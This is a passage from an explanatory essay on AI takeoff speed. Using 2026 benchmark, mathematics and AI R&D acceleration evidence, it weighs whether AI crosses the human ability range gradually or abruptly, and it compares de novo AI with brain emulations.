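These results partly support both sides of the debate. Epoch would reject or revise work that met only 65% of its requirements, so a system can improve for a long time before it can do a job alone, as Yudkowsky expected. But people can correct flawed work and still save time, and some tasks are easier than others. Epoch dropped making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. If AI takes over thousands of such tasks at different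 times, the overall effect on employers can be gradual even when each task has a sharp threshold.

OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar mixture. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs AI models. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

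In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same company's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. He compares an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability with OpenAI's internal figure for September, which was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. The low figure partly reflects how varied the work is. If agents succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and still complete 46% of tasks about 15 times as long, length isn't the main factor in whether they succeed. Some tasks employees assign may also be impossible for anyone. Naam's comparison is good evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers, but weaker evidence that its abilities are improving slowly.

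### Mathematics as a fast crossing

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can move through the human range when computers can check the answers:

- In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal.
- In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at that year's contest. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.
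- In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.
- In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse*.
- In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The same month brought a proof, found with the help of AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

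In 16 months, AI went from solving math problems at the level of a very talented teenager to solving ones that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Chess programs, by contrast, took about 30 years to go from beating a tournament player to beating the world champion. The advances in mathematics came a few months apart, so people who followed the field had some warning, but 16 months was far too short for universities to change how they train mathematicians, or for a student to finish a doctorate.

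The pace supports the argument that the human range is narrow. It doesn't support the idea that AI needed one missing insight, because capable systems existed at every stage and developers kept improving them. But some of the gain came from using many agents at once. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents, so its success doesn't show how clever one agent is. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. There is no such check for choosing a research direction or managing a hospital, so AI may cross the human range more slowly in those kinds of work.

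### Whether progress slows at human level

Even if AI reaches human level gradually, it may not stay there for long. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones. A small share of the new neutrons appeared after a delay, so the total number doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. With the same ratio but no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would still have been continuous, but too fast for anyone to react in time.

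For AI, the corresponding question is how much each improvement speeds up the next. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

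The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the previous year as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

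In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that AI must already make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas, so this speeds up overall progress by much less than tenfold. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam disagrees, because the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied.

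Both could be right about the present. AI can greatly increase the productivity of a researcher who still has to choose the problem and catch mistakes. The two disagree about what happens once AI needs less help, which depends on how quickly improvements to AI software become harder to find. Nothing in the record suggests that progress will slow just because AI has reached human level.

The four-year doubling in Christiano's economic test has not begun. World output is growing nowhere near the 19% a year it would require, even though AI can already solve problems that no mathematician could. This favours Yudkowsky's view that output may give little warning of what AI can do. It doesn't refute Christiano, who expected the four-year doubling to come before a one-year doubling, because neither has happened. People who want an early warning should still watch what AI can do and how fast AI research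 is going, rather than wait for economic growth to change.

### An uneven profile and a human one

AI researchers call the abilities of current systems jagged, meaning that the systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. GPT-6 Astra beats the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but it mistook an error in its own experiment for a discovery. Its strengths also vary across benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, a difference of about five months at the recent pace of progress.

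The gaps between kinds of work are much larger. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose horizons in the best and worst fields differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. If horizons in every field double every 3.6 months, the worst field will reach any given level about three years after the best.

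De novo AI therefore doesn't reach human level at every task at once. It passed people at arithmetic long ago and at chess in 1997, but it still falls short at designing useful experiments. When it matches people at the last task, it will be far better than they are at nearly everything else. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which may be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles by the time it is safe enough to use in all conditions. De novo AI does skip human level in the sense that it never has roughly the abilities of a person, but people still have years in which to use it, study its failures and respond.

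An employer who knew the person an emulation was copied from would have a good idea of which jobs to give the emulation, how it might fail and when to check its work. A government could apply existing professional standards to an emulated doctor much more easily than to an AI that is brilliant at diagnosis but unreliable at something no human doctor gets wrong. This advantage of emulation doesn't depend on whether AI built from scratch passes through human level gradually or leaps past it, but it lasts only while the emulated mind stays close to the original.

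The same human profile could make emulations arrive more abruptly. AI takes over work piece by piece because it becomes good at different tasks at different times. An emulated accountant could do the whole job, including the parts that require judgement, as soon as it was cheap enough. Emulations for other professions could follow as quickly as owners could scan people who work in them. The economy might therefore have less time to adjust to emulations than it has had to adjust to AI, even though employers would understand emulations better.
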